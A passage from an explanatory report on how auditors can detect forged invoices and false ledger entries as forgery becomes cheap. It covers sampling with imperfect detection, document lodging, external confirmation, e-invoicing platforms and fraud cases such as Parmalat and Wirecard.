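To catch a false entry, the auditor has to draw it and then recognise it as false. Detection probability, d, is the chance of recognising a false item after drawing it. Each draw therefore exposes a false entry with probability p × d, and the formula becomes:

n = ln β / ln(1 − pd)

With 3% of entries false, the results are:

| Detection probability (d) | Entries needed for a 95% chance of catching one | Chance of catching one with 99 entries |
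|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 199 | 78% |
| 0.106 | 941 | 27% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0% |

The 0.106 is the rate at which loan reviewers in the study by Ren and colleagues gave a reason that matched a real alteration. It is an illustration, because three people doing an ordinary review of loan files can't represent auditors vouching invoices. The rate also depends on what counts as a catch. In two of the 14 successful cases, the reviewer asked for more information without marking the file as suspicious. Without those two, d is 0.091 and the required sample is about 1,100.

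When d is zero, even an auditor who examines all 40,000 documents accepts all 1,200 false ones.

The reviewers caught none of the 31 altered files that had no contradictions, but this doesn't prove that d was zero for such files. If the judgements were independent, a detection probability as high as 9% would still produce no catches about 5% of the time. Ren and colleagues point out that most of the 31 were credit-card statements, so the type of document may have affected the result.

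An average value of d can mislead an auditor who has many clients. Suppose half of the companies with false entries have careless forgers, whose documents the auditor catches 21.2% of the time, and the other half have careful forgers, whose documents the auditor never catches. The average is 10.6%, so the auditor samples 941 entries. The auditor would almost certainly catch the careless forgers but none of the careful ones, so the overall chance of success is about 50%, not 95%, and drawing more entries would not raise it.

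Real samples may be much smaller than 941. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) cites evidence that auditors then often sampled only 25 to 30 items. If 3% of entries were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false entry 60% of the time. With d at 0.106, the auditor would catch at least one only 9% of the time.

Vets have a similar problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection, because some infected animals test negative. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review the methods vets use and describe how early sample-size calculations assumed a perfect test, while later ones allowed for missed infections. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists methods for detecting a disease, all of which make this allowance. Auditors could do the same, but they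 would need to know how often they recognize a forged invoice, and nobody has measured that for AI-generated ones.

### Sampling risk and the audit risk model

Auditing standards distinguish between sampling risk and non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the sampled entries differ from the rest of the ledger, and a larger sample reduces it. Non-sampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, including a failure to recognise a false document. The PCAOB warns that this failure would make a test ineffective even if the auditor examined every item.

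The same standard says that good planning and supervision can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level, and its guidance on sample sizes assumes that they have. This is reasonable for mistakes such as misreading a date, but supervision can't help an auditor recognize a forgery by looking at it if it has no visible flaws.

The effect on the whole audit depends on what else the auditor does. Auditors often think about this with the audit risk model:

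audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The PCAOB splits detection risk into one part for analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's travel costs with last year's, and another for tests of details, such as vouching.

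In one of the standard's examples, the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. Inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50%, and analytical procedures have a 30% chance of missing the misstatement. The tests of details can then have about a 33% chance of missing it, because 100% × 50% × 30% × 33% is about 5%.

Suppose that a 3% rate of false entries would be material. A sample of 37 has about a 33% chance of including none of them, which keeps audit risk at 5% if the auditor recognizes every false entry in the sample. If the auditor has only a 10.6% chance of recognizing each one (d = 0.106), the chance of catching none is 89% and audit risk rises to 13%. If d were zero, audit risk would be 15%.

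Those figures may be too low, because the calculation allows for forgery only in the vouching. If the company's main control is a manager who looks at the same receipt image, a forgery that fools the auditor will probably fool the manager too. With control risk at 100% and d at 0.106, audit risk is 27%. The model multiplies the risks as if they were independent, but a good forgery raises several at once.

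Auditors have more productive ways of finding misstatements than vouching. Caster and colleagues describe a study of 259 misstatements that auditors found at insurance companies. Analytical procedures and questions to the client uncovered more than 56% of them, while recalculating figures and vouching uncovered 28%. But such studies include very little fraud, and they count only misstatements that auditors detected, so a forged invoice that fooled everyone would be missing from the data.

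Earlier research also disagrees about how much auditors' mistakes matter. Trader and Huss (1987), in *An investigation of the possible effects of nonsampling error on inference*, modelled two types of mistake and found that one of them had little effect on the auditor's conclusions in "realistic" audits. Audits that were realistic in 1987 may be a poor guide to audits now, because forgery tools have improved far more than auditors' ability to spot forgeries by eye.

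### Estimating how many entries are false

Bonett and Clute (1990), in *Audit sampling with nonsampling errors of the first type*, showed that when an auditor misses false entries, standard methods underestimate both the number and the value of errors in the ledger. They proposed a double-audit plan to correct this. But a second auditor looking at the same forged invoice may well miss it for the same reason, so the second check should use different evidence.

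Medical researchers correct for imperfect tests with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain its derivation in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Let q be the share of items the checker flags and p the share that are actually false. Sensitivity (Se), also called recall, is the share of false items flagged. Specificity (Sp) is the share of genuine items passed, or one minus the false positive rate.

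Flags come from false items that the checker catches and genuine items that it flags by mistake:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 randomly drawn receipts through Claude Sonnet 4 and it flags 90 (9%). In the GPT-4o receipt test, this model had a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 93%. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of (0.09 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.972 + 0.93 − 1), or 2.2%. In a ledger of 40,000 entries, that is about 890 false entries. Counting every flag as a false receipt would have given 3,600.

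The variance formula in Edwards and colleagues gives the estimate a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anything from zero to almost 6%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of genuine receipts in the test.

If Claude flagged only 50 of the 1,000 receipts, the corrected estimate of the share of false receipts would be minus 2.2%, which is impossible. This could be due to chance, or the company's genuine receipts could be easier to recognise than those in the test. Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must be the same in the new data as in the test.

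The correction fails completely when the checker is no better than chance. A checker that flags 30% of false receipts and 30% of genuine ones will flag about 30% of any ledger, however many of the receipts are false. The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is zero in this case, so it gives no estimate. When the checker is only slightly better than chance, the estimate is too unstable to use. If the checker caught 35% of false receipts and still flagged 30% of genuine ones, each extra percentage point of flags would raise the estimate by 20 points.

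False positives matter less if the auditor investigates every flag until it is clear whether the item is false. Meletis and colleagues explain that vets do this when a disease is rare, and can then treat specificity as perfect. The correction becomes p = q / d. If an auditor confirms one false entry in a sample of 99 and d is 0.106, the best estimate is that 9.5% of the ledger is false, or about 3,800 entries. Without the correction, the auditor would estimate about 400.

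### Forging only what the auditor asks for

The formulas treat d as fixed, but a forger can lower it by waiting to see which entries the auditor draws. Suppose a finance director has put 1,200 invented purchases in the ledger and has no documents for them. On Monday the auditor sends a list of 99 entries, about three of them invented, and asks for the invoices by Wednesday.

In the past, the director had to either forge 1,200 invoices in advance, which might take years of evenings, or wait for the list and forge three in two days. Any he failed to produce would count against him. Under PCAOB standards, auditors testing a control should ordinarily treat an item they can't check as a failure of that control. In other tests, they must consider what missing documents imply about the risk of fraud and management's integrity.

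Random sampling therefore worked even against a forger who, given enough time, could have fooled the auditor. The auditor didn't have to recognise a forged invoice if the director couldn't make one by Wednesday. With an image model, the director can make all three on Monday afternoon for about 16 cents, so he no longer risks being exposed by a missing invoice.

Waiting for the list also lets him make better forgeries. If he has 60 hours, he can spend three minutes on each of 1,200 invoices or 20 hours on each of three. With only three to make, he has time to check the arithmetic, look up the supplier's real address and choose invoice numbers that fit the genuine ones. He also avoids keeping 1,200 forgeries that a colleague might find.

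Random sampling is supposed to prevent a dishonest company from knowing which entries the auditor will check. The company still doesn't know when it records the entries, but it finds out before it has to hand over the supporting documents. Forgery is now easy enough that the company can fake the documents for the selected entries in that time.

### Lodging documents before the draw

One remedy is to make the company commit to its documents before the auditor draws the sample, by giving the auditor either a copy of every document or a fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. Changing one digit of an invoice produces a different fingerprint, and with a modern method nobody can practically make a second file with the same fingerprint.

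The company would give the auditor or another outside party 40,000 fingerprints, one for each entry. When the auditor asked for 99 documents, software would calculate their fingerprints and compare them with the list. The finance director could no longer pass off three invoices made on Monday afternoon, because their fingerprints wouldn't match the list. If he had submitted made-up fingerprints for his invented purchases, he would have no files that matched them.

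He could still forge all 1,200 invoices before lodging anything, for about $64 at the price of a medium-quality image. Lodging forces him to prepare a document for every false entry, as in the past, but the work is no longer expensive enough to stop him. An auditor who draws one of those invoices still has the same chance, d, of recognising it as forged.

Lodging does make his task harder in other ways. He has to spread his effort over 1,200 documents and keep them all consistent. If the company lodges the documents themselves, the auditor can use software to compare all 40,000, looking for repeated invoice numbers or a supplier whose files all came from the finance department's program. Fingerprints don't allow this, since they show only whether two files are identical. They better suit a company that wants to keep its documents private until the auditor asks for them.

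Requiring the company to lodge each document within a few days of the transaction is much more useful than setting a single deadline just before the audit. If everything is lodged at the end of the year, the director can look at the annual results and then invent purchases dated in March. With frequent lodging, a March invoice that first appears in December needs explaining.

Honest companies will sometimes fail the check, because resaving an invoice or moving it to a new accounting system can change the file. The company therefore has to keep the exact file it lodged. The auditor has to treat a mismatch as a reason for further checks, since lodging is useless if the auditor simply accepts a replacement.

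No form of lodging can expose a document that looks genuine but was false from the start, a real restaurant bill for a family birthday, or an invoice from a supplier who is part of the fraud.

### When a document still carries information

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study when a test is useful even though the person taking it can cheat. In their model, someone who wants approval can secretly falsify what the test measures, and a decision-maker sees the result and either approves or rejects. Their main example is a carmaker that cheats on an emissions test, but an employee filing an expense claim is in a similar position.

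If falsifying costs nothing, the test result carries no information. The decision-maker can only go by what she believed beforehand, approving everyone if the average case deserves it and rejecting everyone if not. As the cost of falsifying rises, the test becomes more useful, and above a certain cost it can perfectly separate good cases from bad.

An invented example shows the same effect with receipts. Suppose employees submit 1,000 claims, 20 of them made up, and honest employees lose their receipts 5% of the time. Perhaps only four of the 20 dishonest employees can produce a receipt when forgery is hard, but all 20 can when it is easy.

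| | Forgery is hard | Forgery is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a receipt | 935 | 951 |
| Share of these that are false | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Claims without a receipt | 65 | 49 |
| Share of these that are false | 25% | 0% |

Asking for a receipt is a good way to find doubtful claims when forgery is hard. If forgery is easy, 2.1% of the claims with receipts are false, slightly more than the 2% among all claims, because the only people without receipts are honest employees who lost them. An employer that rejects claims without receipts then punishes only honest people.

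Forgery has deterrents besides the price of an image. Perez-Richet and Skreta include expected fines, damage to reputation and the discomfort of lying. A receipt can still be informative if most employees would hate to forge one or fear losing their jobs. But the expected punishment depends on d, the chance of getting caught. If d is close to zero, even a severe penalty has little effect, and the receipt mainly separates people willing to lie from those who aren't.

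Their model also covers people who falsify although they deserve approval. When falsifying is expensive enough, the decision-maker can set the pass mark above her real standard. Deserving people who fall short of the mark then exaggerate to reach it, while undeserving people find this too expensive. The Malaysian golf-club manager was in a loosely similar position when he forged invoices for thermometers that the club had actually received. This approach fails when a fake image costs a few cents, because undeserving people can afford one too.

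An earlier model by Lacker and Weinberg (1989) covers contracts between people who share risks. As Perez-Richet and Skreta summarise it, the parties can write a contract that gives nobody a reason to falsify, but they may do better with one that leads to some falsification. A flat meal allowance is of the first kind, since a false receipt can't increase it. An employer that finds the allowance too expensive might reasonably keep reimbursing actual costs and accept that a few employees will pad their claims.

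Perez-Richet and Skreta conclude that if falsifying is free, a test can be informative only if there is a way to detect falsification. For an auditor, that means either raising d or checking the claim against something other than the document.

### When random checks deter

Checking every claim at its source would be expensive, but the threat of a check can deter people who are never checked. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied agreements between two people in which only one knows the true outcome, such as a business's profit or the size of an insured loss. The other can learn it only through verification, which the first person pays for. If verification must follow a fixed rule, the best agreement requires it only when the outcome is bad enough, just as an insurance policy with a deductible leads to claims only for larger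 losses.

Townsend then showed that random verification can be better for both sides. The person first reports the outcome, and a lottery with agreed odds decides whether anyone verifies it. Fewer checks save money, and the risk of a check keeps the person honest. Checks can be rarer when the penalty for lying is heavier.

Suppose an employee can gain $100 from a false claim but would lose $1,900 if her employer found out. If c is the chance of discovery, she expects to gain $100 × (1 − c) and lose $1,900 × c, so the claim stops being worthwhile when c exceeds 5%. An employer whose checks always reveal the truth has to check just over 5% of claims to deter her. If each check costs $20, checking costs about $1 per claim submitted.

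This depends on the model's assumption that verification always reveals the truth. If the employer only looks at the receipt again and d is 0.106, it has to check about 47% of claims to get the same 5% chance of discovery. If d is below 0.05, even checking every claim won't deter the employee. Random checks therefore need to use records from the merchant, bank or another source that the employee doesn't control.

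The employer could also deter fraud with fewer checks by making the penalty harsher. If the employee stood to lose $9,900 instead of $1,900, checking just over 1% of claims would be enough. But checks sometimes go wrong. A merchant's clerk might fail to find a genuine bill, and a harsher penalty would then do more harm to an honest employee. An employer should therefore check somewhat more often and punish less severely than the simplest version of the model suggests.

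Employees also need to know about the checks. In the model, both sides know the odds of a check before anyone makes a report, so an employer that checks claims secretly will catch some forgers but deter few.

Lodging documents before the draw follows the same order as this model, with the report first and the lottery second. Lodging and random checks at the source work better together, because lodging stops the company from changing its claim after the draw, and the checks can expose a claim that was false from the start.

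Deterrence is weaker against a finance director who is hiding a large loss, so the auditor still has to find the false entries. The director may gain far more than $100 from each one, and he might lose his job anyway if the true results came out.

### A two-stage sample

An auditor can combine quick document checks with a smaller number of slower checks at the source. Suppose the auditor sets aside the largest entries to examine individually and draws 400 of the remaining 40,000 at random. The auditor first does ordinary vouching on all 400, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. Twelve of the documents look suspicious.

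In the second stage, the auditor verifies all 12 suspicious entries at the source, along with 100 drawn at random from the 388 that looked fine. At 30 minutes each, these 112 checks take 56 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 400. Suppose eight of the 12 suspicious entries and three of the 100 others turn out to be false.

The three false entries suggest a rate of 3% among the 388 that passed the first stage, or about 12 entries. Adding the eight suspicious ones gives an estimate of about 20 false entries in the sample of 400, or 4.9%. At that rate, about 1,960 of the 40,000 would be false. An auditor who followed up only the suspicious documents would have found the same eight and estimated 2%, or 800.

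The second stage also measures d for this company's own documents, so the auditor doesn't have to use a rate from an experiment with different people and forgeries. Vouching caught eight of an estimated 20 false entries, so d was about 0.4.

The result is still imprecise because it depends heavily on three entries. The true share of false entries among those that looked fine could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. This puts the share of false entries in the whole sample between about 3% and 10%, before allowing for sampling error in the first draw. Checking more normal-looking documents would narrow the range.

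Those 100 checks are the part an auditor under time pressure is most likely to drop, since nothing seems wrong with the documents. They are also the only part of the design that can catch a forgery with no visible flaw. The auditor should draw them after the company has handed over its documents and not tell the company which they are, so that nobody can warn a friendly supplier.

If the auditor only wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, the original formula gives the number of source checks, because a random selection from a random sample is itself random. If 3% of entries are false, the auditor needs 99 checks when a check always reveals a false entry, and 110 when it does so 90% of the time.

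When d is low enough, source checks can be a better use of time than vouching. One source check takes 30 minutes, in which the auditor could vouch six documents. With d at 0.106, vouching six documents exposes a false entry less often than one reliable source check does. The two are about equal when d is one in six. The auditor would still do some vouching because it also catches honest mistakes, such as an expense recorded in the wrong year.

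Missing replies are a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of the 100 sources never answer, and three of the 80 that do answer expose a false entry. The estimated rate for the whole sample is still 4.9% if all 20 unanswered cases are genuine, but 24% if they are all false. The PCAOB lets auditors leave such items unexamined only if counting them all as misstated would not change the conclusion. Otherwise, auditors should consider other procedures. Another copy of the invoice from the company would not resolve a suspicion of forgery, so the auditor needs a second source to ask.

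## Records that the claimant does not control

A company can fake an invoice in minutes, but its bank's records, its customer's reply and the tax authority's copy of the invoice are harder to fake. Fraudsters have still passed off false versions of these records, usually by corrupting the person who supplies them or by taking control of the channel used to send them.

### Writing to the bank or the customer

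Suppose a company's ledger shows $5 million in a bank account and $300,000 that a customer owes for machinery. The auditor can ask for external confirmation, which is a written reply that the bank and the customer each send directly to the auditor. If the customer replies that it owes only $40,000, the company has to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, such as a payment still in transit at year-end.

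In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) governs this process for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash that third parties hold and money that customers owe for goods or services, it generally requires auditors either to confirm the amounts with the outside party or to look directly at that party's records.

Much of the standard concerns who handles the messages. The auditor has to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies without going through the company. If a customer sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask for it again, and an answer given only by phone does not count as a reply. Warning signs include an unsigned reply or one from an address other than the one on the request. An online service can carry the messages unless the company can override the service's controls, for example because it owns the service.

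The request can state the $300,000 balance and ask the customer to agree, or leave a blank for the customer to fill in. The blank form may give better evidence, since the customer has to look up the balance, but fewer customers may reply. Some requests ask for an answer only if the customer disagrees. Silence may then mean that the customer agrees or that it threw the letter away, so the PCAOB doesn't accept these requests as sufficient on their own.

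A bank's reply is strong evidence that the $5 million was in the account on a given date. But the company may have pledged the money to a lender, so the auditor should also consider asking the bank about loans and guarantees. A customer's reply shows that the customer accepts the debt, though perhaps not that it can pay. A side agreement may also let the customer return the machinery, which is why the standard calls for auditors to consider confirming the terms of risky or unusual deals.

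Confirmation takes the auditor far longer than vouching. The people asked get nothing for answering, and many don't. If experience suggests that customers won't reply, the standard lets the auditor rely on other evidence of what they owe, including purchase orders and shipping documents that the company received from outsiders, but a model can forge these documents. Later payments from the customer are better evidence if the auditor can trace them in the bank's own records.

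Auditors have often failed to follow the basic procedure. According to a release from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the PCAOB rewrote the standard partly because inspections kept finding problems and enforcement cases involved auditors who had lost control of the confirmation process.

### Parmalat's bank letter

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, reported €4.2 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2002. Almost all of it, €3.95 billion, was supposedly in a Bank of America account in New York that belonged to Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The account did not exist. In its complaint against Parmalat, the SEC (2003) alleged that Bonlat's auditors had certified the subsidiary's financial statements based on a forged bank confirmation.

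Italian prosecutors confirmed that the forgers used a scanner to make the bank's documents, according to The CFO's *Parmalat*. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* reports that they also used scissors and glue.

The auditors, the Italian affiliate of Grant Thornton, wrote to Bank of America again in December 2003, this time under pressure from Italy's market regulator. The bank replied with a three-line fax. According to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*, the bank said that it had no current account relationship with Bonlat and that the earlier confirmation, dated 6 March 2003, was false. An honest answer from the bank's staff could have exposed the fraud nine months earlier.

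Parmalat executives testified that the chairman of the Grant Thornton affiliate and the partner in charge of the audit knew the company's true position and helped set up the fraud. Storelli describes these as allegations that the courts were still considering in 2005. If they were true, stricter rules on sending the letter would have done little good, because the auditors following them were part of the fraud.

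A second audit firm, Deloitte, was responsible for the group's accounts as a whole but relied on Grant Thornton for most of the offshore companies. Deloitte could and should have written to the bank directly instead of relying on Grant Thornton's file, because the account held more than nine tenths of the group's cash.

### Wirecard's trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. For years it had told its auditor, EY, that a trustee was holding the money on its behalf in escrow accounts in Asia. EY asked the trustee for confirmation and received a true answer in 2016.

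The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes the exchange using emails and court testimony. The trustee was Citadelle, a small firm in Singapore, and the accounts supposedly held about €150 million. EY wrote to Citadelle in February and March 2016 to confirm the balances. Citadelle's director, Shan Rajaratnam, replied that the firm had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015.

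EY then asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, wrote back that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation from another department would surely follow. Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors they didn't know what "direct cash" meant.

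EY sent the awkward answer to Wirecard, the company it was auditing, which gave Wirecard the chance to get it changed. EY could instead have asked OCBC, the Singapore bank where the accounts were said to be. EY has argued that bank secrecy laws prevented this and that it was legally required to rely on the trustee. But the account holder could presumably have authorised the bank to reply, and a refusal to give that authorisation would have been informative.

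Wirecard's auditor, EY, received the later confirmations directly from Citadelle, the party it had written to, but they were false because Citadelle was helping the fraud. Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard executive who became the main prosecution witness, told the court in Munich that he had made false bank statements and balance confirmations himself. Wirecard passed them to Citadelle, which sent them to EY. Singapore police charged Rajaratnam with 14 counts of falsifying documents.

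By 2020 the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI. Both denied any link to Wirecard, and the company reported that someone had provided "spurious balance confirmations", according to Fortune (2020). But Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* reports that BPI suspended an assistant manager who appeared to have had a hand in one document, and that a BDO marketing officer had fabricated a certificate for EY. It would therefore have been much safer for an auditor to get a reply from each bank's head office, at an address the auditor had looked up, than to rely on a certificate from a branch employee.

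DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines* reports that, according to the Philippine central bank, Wirecard's missing money appeared never to have entered the country. The central bank had no stake in Wirecard's accounts, but nobody had consulted its records in time.

Von Erffa also admitted forging documents that another audit firm, KPMG, had requested during a special audit, according to people cited in The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). The documents concerned a single €50 million payment. He denied any part in the wider fraud. The forgery is an early example of making a document only after an auditor has asked for it.

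### False customers in a lending case

Lenders also use confirmation. When a company borrows against its unpaid invoices, the lender wants to know that the customers who owe the money exist. In 2020, HPS, an investment firm that BlackRock has since bought, began lending this way to companies linked to Bankim Brahmbhatt, a telecoms executive. By August 2024, its exposure had reached about $430 million.

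In August 2025 the lenders sued for more than $500 million, alleging that many, if not all, of the customers' debts were fictitious. Brahmbhatt's lawyer has said that his client disputes the fraud allegations, according to The American Bazaar. By November, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into the companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025).

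HPS hired Deloitte to check invoices with randomly selected customers and later brought in another firm, CBIZ, for annual audits, according to International Business Times UK. Nicholson, in *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*, describes emails that confirmed over $26 million of debts but came from lookalike internet domains rather than the customers' own. One was belgacomics.com, which resembled the name of BICS, a Belgian telecoms company. BICS uses bics.com, but the false address was plausible because the company's name once stood for Belgacom International Carrier Services.

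One of AS 2310's warning signs is a reply from an address other than the one on the request. This sign would not have helped here, because the request and the reply would have used the same false address. A larger random sample would not have helped either if the borrower controlled every inbox.

In July 2025 an HPS employee noticed that an email domain looked wrong. The lenders then compared other addresses with the customers' public websites, and BICS told them that the emails sent in its name were a fraud attempt. Comparing the addresses would have taken a few minutes per customer at any time in the previous five years. The complaint alleges that after the lenders raised the problem, Brahmbhatt's companies sent more fabricated emails to the lenders' auditor.

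Eden, in *The $430 Million Email*, compares this with factoring, in which a finance company buys the invoice and collects the money itself. A factor can phone the customer's accounts department on a number it found independently and ask whether the customer owes the money. It can also check that the payment comes from the customer's own bank account. Eden argues that the borrower in this case had recycled loan money as fake customer payments, so a lender that looked only at the total coming in would have seen nothing wrong.

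Eden, who runs a company that sells software to factors, concedes that factors often neglect these checks with long-standing clients. He says only about 20% of them verify invoices continuously, but he cites no source.

A fraudster can also invent a third party, so that a lender who writes to it for confirmation is in fact writing to the borrower. In June 2026 Manhattan prosecutors accused six people and two companies of stealing more than $76.4 million from commercial lenders. The indictment alleges that the group used sham invoices and a supposed third-party escrow service that worked like the defendants' own bank, according to Hoodline's *Manhattan DA Says $76M ‘Phantom Invoice’ Plot Bled Lenders Dry* (2026).

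The Parmalat and Wirecard frauds did not depend on generative AI, and neither did the scheme that HPS and its fellow lenders allege. Parmalat's forgers used a scanner, Wirecard collapsed two years before ChatGPT came out, and the lenders say the alleged telecoms fraud began in 2018 or earlier. A language model would make it easier to build a false customer's website and answer its emails, but the lender would still be exposed because it got the customer's email address from the borrower.

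### The tax authority's copy of an invoice

A growing number of countries require businesses to send their invoices through a government platform. This system, called clearance e-invoicing, is designed to collect VAT, but it also gives auditors a record to compare with the company's copy.

Italy has required most domestic invoices to go through a government system since 2019. Poland's newer system, KSeF, works in a similar way. Suppose a Polish furniture maker sells chairs to an office for 60,000 złoty plus 23% VAT, a total of 73,800 złoty.

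1. The furniture maker's accounting software writes the invoice as a structured data file and sends it to KSeF.
2. KSeF checks that the file has the right format and that the sender has permission to issue invoices for that company. It then gives the invoice a unique number and stores it.
3. The office downloads the invoice from KSeF, pays the 73,800 złoty and claims back the 13,800 złoty of VAT.

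CMS's *Cross‑Border Tax Forecast 2026 in Poland* (2026) explains that under Poland's system an invoice legally exists only once the finance ministry's platform has validated it. A PDF or paper document is no longer an invoice in itself.

KSeF is very effective against all three ways of making a false document with AI. If the office's finance director adds a zero to a PDF of a 6,000-złoty invoice, the registered version still shows 6,000. If he invents an invoice from a real furniture maker, KSeF has no record of it, however convincing the image looks. To register one, he would need access to the furniture maker's account.

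The auditor has to consult the platform itself, not a screenshot of it. Printed or emailed copies of KSeF invoices carry a QR code for verification, but a forged invoice could carry a code that opens a lookalike website, so it is safer to look up the invoice on the ministry's own site. The auditor should also search for later corrections, because a supplier can register an invoice in December and reduce it to zero in January.

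Not every "e-invoicing" law creates a record like this.

| | What the law requires | Timetable | Does a tax platform have to register the invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Invoices between businesses go through KSeF | Large businesses since February 2026, most others since April, the smallest from January 2027 | Yes |
| France | Businesses exchange invoices through approved private platforms | All businesses receive and larger ones issue from September 2026; smaller ones issue from September 2027 | No, but the platforms report the data to the tax authority |
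| Germany | Businesses exchange structured data files | Receive since January 2025; larger businesses issue from January 2027, the rest from 2028 | No |
| United Kingdom | VAT invoices become electronic | Planned for April 2029 | Not under current plans |
| EU, trade between member states | Structured invoices, with data reported to tax authorities | July 2030 | No, but suppliers must report the data |

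A German supplier can email an invoice directly to the buyer as a data file. Software can fake such a file more easily than a PDF, since there is no typeface or logo to imitate. The auditor gets a file that is easy to read and compare, but does not get an independent copy.

Poland's system, KSeF, also has gaps. Suppliers can issue an invoice offline and upload it later, and errors carry no penalties until the end of 2026, according to MDDP's *Poland sets out plans for phased rollout of mandatory e-invoicing from 2026*. For now, a missing record may therefore have an innocent explanation. Foreign suppliers generally don't have to use KSeF, so a forger could also invent a foreign supplier.

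From 2027, Polish businesses will have to include the KSeF number when they pay an invoice, which should let an auditor match each bank payment to one registered invoice. MDDP reports that the government has delayed the requirement until then.

### A registered invoice for chairs that never arrived

KSeF doesn't check that the goods on an invoice exist. If the furniture maker registers an invoice for chairs it never made, the invoice still has a valid number, and the office can use it to claim 13,800 złoty of VAT. The furniture maker is supposed to pay the same amount to the tax authority, but in a common fraud, the supplier is a shell company that disappears without paying.

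Mexico's electronic invoicing system has accepted millions of invoices for transactions that never took place. Nearly all businesses have had to issue electronic invoices since 2014, and each invoice needs a digital stamp from the tax authority or a provider it has approved. In 2019 the authority said it had identified about 8,200 companies that had issued some 8.8 million false invoices. It estimated the evaded tax at about 354 billion pesos, then roughly $18 billion.

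The same system helps find such suppliers, because the authority can see both what a company sells and what it buys. A furniture maker that invoices for 10,000 chairs without ever buying wood or hiring anyone is suspicious. Mexico publishes the names of companies it has caught, so an auditor there can compare a client's suppliers with the list, though the fraudster may have switched to a new company by the time the old one is listed.

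Clearance therefore makes fraud harder mainly because the fraudster must find or create a willing supplier. An employee claiming $100 for an invented dinner would rarely go to that trouble, but a finance director hiding a large loss might.

### Signed receipts, bank feeds and site visits

A merchant's till can sign a receipt to prove where it came from. Since 2017 most Austrian businesses that take cash have needed a till with a security device that signs each sale. The printed receipt normally has a QR code containing the till's identifier, the receipt number, the time, the total at each tax rate and the signature. Each signature also links to the previous sale, which makes it harder for a merchant to delete a sale later.

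If an employee changes €100 to €180 on a receipt signed under Austria's cash register system, the new total no longer matches the signature, and she can't make a valid one without the signing device. But the code on the receipt doesn't list the food, so she could change a children's meal to a client's starter at the same price. She could also submit a genuine receipt that another customer left behind. Austria introduced the system to stop merchants hiding sales, so an employer that wants to check signatures needs software and the right certificates.

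A bank feed, which lenders already use to check incomes, can give an auditor a company's transactions directly from its bank. It shows that the company paid the furniture maker 73,800 złoty on a certain day, but not whether the company received any chairs or whether the furniture maker later returned most of the money to the finance director. The bank or the company pays for the connection, and each extra transaction then costs almost nothing to check. The auditor has to receive the feed from the bank, because a spreadsheet the company has downloaded is as easy to edit as any other file.

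Physical inspection works well for goods such as chairs. The auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the items, then picks items in the building and looks for them in the ledger. A visit takes hours and may add travel costs, so inspection suits stock, machines and building work better than lunches. It can't establish who owns the items, and a company with several sites may move them from one to the next ahead of the auditor. The auditor also has to open some of the boxes, because the contents may not match the label. In the 1980s MiniScribe, an American maker of disk drives, packed bricks in boxes and passed them off as drives.

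Even a short visit can be useful. Republic World (2025) reports that an HPS representative went to Brahmbhatt's offices in July 2025 and found them closed. But HPS already had doubts by then. A visit in 2020 might have found a busy office, which would not have shown whether BICS owed Brahmbhatt's business anything.

### What makes a record independent

A record must meet three conditions to verify a claim: its maker has no stake in the claim, it reaches the checker by a route the claimant can't interfere with, and it concerns the fact in question. Wirecard's trustee failed the first condition, and the emails from belgacomics.com failed the second. A registered invoice fails the third if the auditor wants to know whether the goods arrived.

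| Record | No stake in the claim? | Route the claimant can't touch? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's reply | Usually, though an employee may help the fraudster | Yes, if the auditor finds the address | The balance on one date |
| Customer's reply | Not if the customer is a friend or a related company | Yes, if the auditor finds the address | That the customer accepts the debt |
| Registered e-invoice | The platform has none, but the supplier may | Yes, if the auditor consults the platform | That the supplier issued the invoice |
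| Signed till receipt | The merchant usually has none | No, but the signature exposes changes | Amount, time and till |
| Bank feed | The bank has none | Yes, if it comes straight from the bank | That money moved |
| Site visit | The auditor makes the record | Mostly, though the company can stage the scene | That the goods exist |

An employee can keep a digitally signed receipt for a month before submitting it, because any change will invalidate the signature. The data on a passport chip is protected in the same way. Most other records have no such protection, so the auditor has to control how they reach the audit from their source.

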